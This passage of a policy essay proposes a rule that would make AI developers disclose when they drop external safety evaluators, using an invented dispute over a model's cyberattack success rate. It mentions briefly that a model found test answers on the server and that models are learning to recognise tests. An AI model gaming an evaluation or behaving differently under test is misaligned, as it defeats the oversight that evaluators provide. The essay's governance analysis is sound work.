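Both sides may have measured correctly. If the tasks are a random sample of the attacks that matter, the evaluator's figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the true rate for eight-hour attempts could be slightly below 50%. The 19-point gap is probably due to the time limit, which the framework doesn't specify. GAAP would at least narrow a dispute over accounts, but evaluators have no equivalent, and Brundage and colleagues note that the criteria for passing or failing a test are often implicit. Governments have begun developing shared methods, for instance in the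 International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), but a disclosure rule can't wait for agreement on how long a test should last.

### Which developers and which evaluators

Item 304 applies to companies that must have an auditor, and each normally has one main auditor. An AI developer may have five evaluators or none, so the rule has to define which developers and which evaluators it covers.

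The Illinois audit law sets a revenue threshold of $500 million for developers. A test based on revenue alone can miss a developer that spends billions on training before it has much to sell. The FRONTIER Act's middle tier avoids this by requiring only $50 million of revenue over three years, together with at least $1 billion of spending on AI development. Its top tier, for developers with $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending, contains roughly five companies, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill. The middle tier suits a disclosure rule better because a notice takes little work to write and a smaller developer can also build a dangerous model.

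The rule should cover any evaluator that a developer gives non-public access and asks to test for a catastrophic risk or review a safety claim. The definition can't depend on payment, because METR accepts none, or on job titles, because a developer could start calling its evaluators consultants. The rule would not cover a biologist who only writes test questions or an academic who tests the public product. The FRONTIER Act makes subcontractors share the main verifier's duties, and the rule could similarly cover any subcontractor that reaches its own conclusion.

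The rule should also require the developer to tell the regulator in confidence when an engagement starts, naming the evaluator, the risk it will examine and the date the contract ends. A regulator that never knew of an engagement can't notice that a departure notice is missing. Investors know who audits a company because the auditor signs a published report, but AI developers sometimes mention an evaluator's work in their documents without naming the evaluator.

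Developers may hire fewer evaluators if losing one becomes embarrassing. Where outside testing is optional, this could make the rule do more harm than good, so it should apply only alongside a duty to have such testing. The Illinois audit may not be enough. As DLA Piper (2026) describes it, the auditor reports on the developer's internal controls and on whether the developer complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, which need not involve testing a model again. A developer that releases a model without outside testing for a listed risk should also have to say so, because otherwise a developer with no evaluators would have the cleanest record.

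Developers may also hire less demanding evaluators from the start, such as those known for one-hour tests, and the rule doesn't stop them. Publishing the test conditions would make this choice easier to see but wouldn't prevent it.

### When an evaluator has been dropped

Evaluators often leave without resigning or being dismissed, when a contract for one model runs out and no new contract follows. The rule should treat an evaluator as dropped if:

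- either side ends the engagement early, or the developer withdraws the access that the evaluator needs to finish;
- the contract expires while a disagreement or warning is unresolved;
- the contract expires and the developer releases its next covered model without asking the evaluator back.

The third case will often be innocent. If there was no disagreement or warning, it would be enough for the developer to give the evaluator's name and the dates of its work in one line of the report it publishes with the new model. Full notices would then be rare enough for people to read them. In the hypothetical example, the second condition applies, so under the rule the developer dropped its evaluator on May 14 even though it dismissed nobody.

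A developer might claim that it had only paused the contract. The PCAOB's *AS 1310*, which requires auditors to notify the SEC of a departure, sets a five-day deadline that starts when the auditor determines that the relationship has ended. An evaluator should likewise be able to start the deadline by determining that its relationship with the developer has ended.

The developer might also announce in March, before the bad result arrives, that it will let the contract lapse in May. Debevoise's *Governance Considerations for Replacing External Auditors* (2026) describes a duty to update an early notice once the relationship with an auditor ends, and that duty would work here with little change.

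### A new test for disagreements

Item 304 tests whether the auditor would have mentioned an unsettled dispute in its report. This works because every auditor writes a report in a known form, and professional standards determine what belongs in it. An evaluator might produce a page of scores, a long critique or nothing public, so nobody can say what it would have mentioned. The Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessments as a way to confirm or supplement a developer's own work "where appropriate", which is much less defined than a standard audit opinion.

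A workable replacement is to ask what would have followed if the developer had accepted the evaluator's view:

> A disagreement is a difference of opinion between the people responsible for the evaluator's conclusions and the people who decide whether to release the model. It counts if accepting the evaluator's view would have changed what the developer's safety framework required, or would have shown one of the developer's safety statements to be false or misleading.

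The invented case meets the first condition because a result of 57% would have required stronger safeguards. If the evaluator had measured 46%, the eight-point difference would not count by itself, since both figures are below the threshold. The difference would count if the evaluator said that longer attempts might well reach 50% and that the developer therefore couldn't rule out having crossed the threshold. Because the test compares conclusions rather than scores, it would also cover a dispute between 49% and 51%. A difference that small could easily be chance, but the developer can say so in its notice.

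The second condition is necessary because developers write their own frameworks, and a vague framework might require nothing specific. The draft borrows an idea from S. 10373, which would make verifiers report whether a developer's public statements about catastrophic risk conflict with the verifiers' findings.

The rule can keep Item 304's exception for incomplete facts. Suppose the evaluator learns that the model had found the answers to some tasks on the test server, and lowers the model's score to 41%. If the evaluator then accepts that the model is below the threshold, there is no disagreement to report.

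The developer should describe settled disagreements to the regulator but not to the public. Unlike a company that needs a clean audit opinion, a developer can go ahead while its evaluator still objects, so leaving settled disagreements out of the public notice would lose less information than it would with auditors. Publishing all of them might also discourage developers from showing evaluators early drafts, a practice that led Anthropic to correct one of its reports. The regulator should still be told about them because an evaluator may have settled by giving way.

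### Warnings that nobody disputed

Each of Item 304's four reportable events has a fairly close equivalent:

| Auditor's warning | Evaluator's warning |
|---|---|
| The company lacks necessary internal controls | The developer lacks the procedures to follow its own framework; for example, nobody has the authority to delay a release |
| The auditor can't rely on managers' statements | The evaluator can't rely on what the developer told it, or the developer released a different version of the model from the one it tested |
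| The audit needs to expand, and it doesn't | The evaluator needs more time or access to reach the conclusion it was hired to reach, and doesn't get it |
| New information undermines the accounts or an earlier audit report | New evidence undermines a safety claim or the evaluator's own earlier conclusion |

The third row could apply to almost every evaluation, because evaluators almost always want more access. According to Brundage and colleagues, testing periods rarely exceed a few weeks. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need to examine models' inner workings because models are getting better at recognising tests, and that without such access it may soon become hard to verify claims about loss of control. If every request for more access counted, every notice would contain the same complaint. The draft therefore covers a limit only if the evaluator told the developer that the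 limit prevented it from reaching a conclusion the contract called for.

A departure notice probably only needs to state what the evaluator asked for and what it received. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw adverse inferences when a developer refuses access without adequate justification, which makes sense for a full audit.

### The deadline

Item 304's four-business-day deadline suits investors, who may trade on incomplete information until the notice is filed. Most of the risk from a dangerous model begins when people can use it or when the developer starts using it internally. The notice should therefore be due within four business days or by the model's release, whichever comes first. In the invented case, the ordinary deadline would be Thursday, May 20, but the planned release moves it to Tuesday, May 18.

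Internal use is harder to handle because outsiders can't see when it begins, and a developer may already be using the model when the evaluator reports. The rule would have to rely on the four-day limit for internal use.

A departure notice is also too slow for an emergency. The FRONTIER Act would give a verifier no more than 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce to an imminent catastrophic risk. That duty would also apply to former verifiers if the regulations extended it to them. The purpose of the departure notice is to keep an adverse result from disappearing when the evaluator who found it leaves.

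### The public notice and the confidential annex

An auditor's objection is rarely dangerous to publish, but an evaluator's might show attackers how to get the most out of a model. The UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, summarises an article by its Canadian counterpart that suggests where to divide the material. Evaluators should state a test's purpose and method clearly, but withhold sensitive datasets and techniques for defeating safeguards. The developer's public notice could read:

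> Our contract with [evaluator] expired on May 14, 2027, and we did not renew it. [Evaluator] had tested [model] for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. We disagreed about whether the model had reached the 50% threshold in our safety framework. We measured 38%, allowing one hour per task. [Evaluator] measured 57%, allowing eight hours, and recommended longer tests, which nobody has run. We do not believe the model has reached the threshold, and we are releasing it today without the additional safeguards. No other outside evaluator has tested it for this risk.

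The confidential annex, which goes to the regulator on the same day, would contain:

- the evaluator's full report and the developer's written response;
- the tasks, the records of the model's attempts, and the tools and prompts that each side used;
- the contract, including any terms on confidentiality and publication;
- the correspondence about renewal;
- any settled disagreements from the past two years.

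The developer could move material from the notice to the annex only if it described what it had withheld and why. In a few cases even the score might be too sensitive to include, and the notice could then include only the fact that the two results fell on opposite sides of the threshold. The FRONTIER Act lets officials ask for a review of redactions they consider too broad, but the review can take 30 days. S. 10373 has the verifier check the developer's redactions, which is likely to be quicker because the verifier has already seen the material.

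Notices may still become formulaic, as most reports of auditor changes have. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of auditing in other fields, cites a similar experience with the disclosure of climate risks. Despite SEC guidance, some companies disclosed nothing and others used boilerplate, while a few gave useful figures. The draft is meant to limit boilerplate by requiring the threshold, both results and the conditions of each test. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, likewise includes context such as who the evaluators are, because a rigorous test can mislead readers if the developer reports it selectively.

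This works less well for disputes without numbers. If an evaluator thinks a safety argument is weak, the notice should quote both the developer's claim and the evaluator's conclusion, so developers would have to accept that someone else wrote part of their notice.

### The evaluator's reply

The former auditor's letter has two weaknesses. The auditor can decline to write it, and the company files it. Evaluators' contracts may also forbid them to say anything. Raji and colleagues describe how HireVue, which sells hiring software, controlled the scope of an audit it had commissioned, handled all public communication about the results, and made people sign a nondisclosure agreement to read them.

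The draft therefore requires the evaluator to send its reply directly to the regulator, which publishes it next to the notice. It cancels any contract term that would prevent this. The evaluator would have seven days, the time the FRONTIER Act gives a verifier to respond to a developer's plans for corrective action. If the developer filed on May 18, the reply would be due on May 25. To avoid the vagueness of some British auditors' statements, the reply would answer fixed questions:

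| Question | Reply in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Does the notice correctly describe how the engagement ended? | Yes |
| Does it describe every disagreement and warning? | Yes |
| Does it report your results fairly? | Not entirely. The success rate was still rising at eight hours |
| Did a lack of time or access prevent a conclusion? | No, but longer tests might have given a higher score |
| Can you still rely on what the developer told you? | Yes |
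| Has the developer withheld anything that would change a reader's view? | No |

The third answer is the useful one because it shows that 57% was probably not the model's limit, which the developer had little reason to volunteer. An evaluator could also answer "cannot say", but would have to explain why.

Evaluators may prefer silence because they need access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues expect this dependence to put implicit pressure on evaluators to soften their conclusions. A compulsory reply helps somewhat, since an evaluator that answers only what the law requires hasn't singled out the developer. It doesn't help if the evaluator avoided raising the problem during the engagement, because under the draft, as under Item 304, a doubt the evaluator never mentioned is not reportable. An evaluator that wants to be hired again can therefore say less during the engagement, and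 penalties for knowingly leaving something out of the reply would not apply.

The evaluator also needs protection from lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from claims over losses when a catastrophic risk materialises, but it doesn't clearly protect them if a developer sues over a critical statement before anything has gone wrong. The draft rule would protect any honest answer in the evaluator's reply, much as Section 10A protects auditors' confidential reports.

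EY had no formal way to answer Super Micro's later findings against it. If a developer makes new claims about the disputed result within a year of an evaluator's departure, the evaluator should be able to add to its reply.

### Second opinions

In accounting, a second opinion can be a sign of opinion shopping, but in AI evaluation it is often good practice. A developer may use several evaluators at once, and when two results conflict, it is natural to ask a third evaluator. A rule that treated additional opinions as suspicious would discourage useful checks.

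Still, a developer can shop for a result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose the model's true success rate in eight-hour attempts is 57%. An evaluator that draws its own sample of 100 tasks has about a 7% chance of counting fewer than 50 successes. If the developer tries five such evaluators, the chance that at least one gives it a result below the threshold is

$$1-(1-0.07)^5\approx0.30$$

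The developer could then publish the favourable result and let the other four contracts lapse. Item 304 would not reveal this, because it covers only consultations with the auditor the company hires. The draft instead requires the developer to list every evaluator it asked to examine the same question, before or after the disagreement, with each evaluator's result and test conditions.

Test conditions matter more than the number of evaluators. If a second evaluator repeated the test with a one-hour limit and measured 41%, the developer could truthfully say that independent testing had found the model below the threshold. A list giving the time limit with each score, 41% at one hour and 57% at eight hours, would show why the results differed.

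The new evaluator should also speak to the old one before starting, as auditors do, and the developer should have to permit this. This conversation might be more useful here than in accounting, since the new evaluator could rerun the disputed test under both time limits.

### Who enforces it

The SEC has the staff and legal power to enforce Item 304, and companies that want to sell securities have to deal with it. No American agency has comparable power over AI developers. In Illinois, the attorney general enforces the audit law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest developer the law covers, and far less for the others. The FRONTIER Act also sets penalties of up to $1 million, but it counts each day as a separate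 violation, so a notice that was 90 days late could bring penalties of up to $90 million.

The bill's proposed regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, seems best suited to receive the notices. The office would already handle verifiers' confidential reports, which the bill exempts from public records requests. It could also find out who was right, which the SEC does not normally do in a dispute under Item 304, because the bill would let it order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate a finding. In the invented case, it could have a third party repeat the test with a time limit the regulator considered realistic for a serious attacker.

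This would also be fairer to developers. Evaluators can overestimate a danger, and a developer that was right would otherwise be left with an unresolved public disagreement. The drawback is delay, or a release that goes ahead before the disagreement is resolved, since the draft gives the regulator no power to stop it.

### Letting someone else choose the evaluator

A disclosure rule leaves developers free to choose and drop their evaluators, which may be the real problem. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, support the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers because the public learned of recent hacking incidents only when OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose them. They point out that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. Those companies do choose their auditors, however, and the bill would likewise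 let developers choose their verifiers. A licence sets a minimum standard, but developers could still choose the least demanding licensed verifier.

The evidence for taking the choice of auditor away from the audited company is better than the evidence for disclosure. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when their pay came from a common pool instead of from the firms they audited. They also cite studies of car inspections that found owners who can choose their inspector favour lenient ones and tend not to return to a testing station that fails their car. They conclude that a regulator or accreditation body should choose auditors, or that a central fund should pay them.

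The trial's results may not fully apply to AI. An inspector can remeasure a factory's emissions to see who was right, but the dispute between 38% and 57% is partly about what to measure. Removing the fee would also do little for METR, which depends on developers for access rather than money. A central fund would need to be paired with a legal right of access.

Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit lasting several weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Two audits a year for each of five developers would therefore cost at most $6 million a year. If each developer spent only about $3.3 billion a year, the minimum for the FRONTIER Act's top tier, a levy of less than 0.04% of their spending would pay for the audits. Qualified people are scarcer. Brundage and colleagues put the number of full-time specialists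 in the field at only a few hundred.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes such a pool, in which the Frontier Model Forum would recruit the founding members and provide the first money. This would be quick to set up, but the Forum's members are the developers, so they would be choosing the evaluators together unless somebody else did it. Brundage and colleagues also mention insurers as possible payers, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. They don't recommend a particular model because they think there is too little evidence.

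A government could do the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, because there are only about five leading developers, this might be faster than building a private market, and more independent. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can keep enough experts or adapt quickly enough, and worry about giving one institution so much power. Secrecy is another risk. The Cato Institute (2026) criticises the Trump administration's plan for evaluating models because the government won't disclose the criteria, the companies involved or its "trusted partners".

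A regulator that chose evaluators would also need a disclosure rule. It might replace a strict evaluator because of lobbying or a change of government, and the public would have as much reason to want an explanation as when a developer drops one. The regulator would write much the same notice, and some other body, perhaps a legislative committee, would receive the annex.

### Protecting people who report directly

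Another option is to let evaluators report serious findings directly to the authorities, as Section 10A does for auditors who discover illegal acts. This suits findings that are too dangerous to publish, and it works even if the developer never drops the evaluator. But according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, AI safety researchers lack legal protection comparable to that of people who look for security flaws in ordinary software, who benefit from companies' promises not to take legal action against them and from Justice Department safeguards.

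The rule should also protect the evaluator's own staff, whose employer may want to keep a client. CalMatters' *AB 1405* describes a California bill that would stop registered AI auditors from retaliating against employees who report wrongdoing. Under the version in the California State Assembly's *AB 1405*, a committee analysis, an auditor couldn't use employment terms to stop its staff from going to the attorney general. If the evaluator in the invented case had decided to lower its score to win a new contract, one of its engineers could have reported that. A departure notice wouldn't have revealed it, because the evaluator would have kept the work.

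Direct reporting of emergencies and offences would probably not have covered the original dispute, however. A score of 57% on simulated attacks is not an imminent catastrophe, and the developer may have broken no law by relying on its own test instead of the evaluator's.
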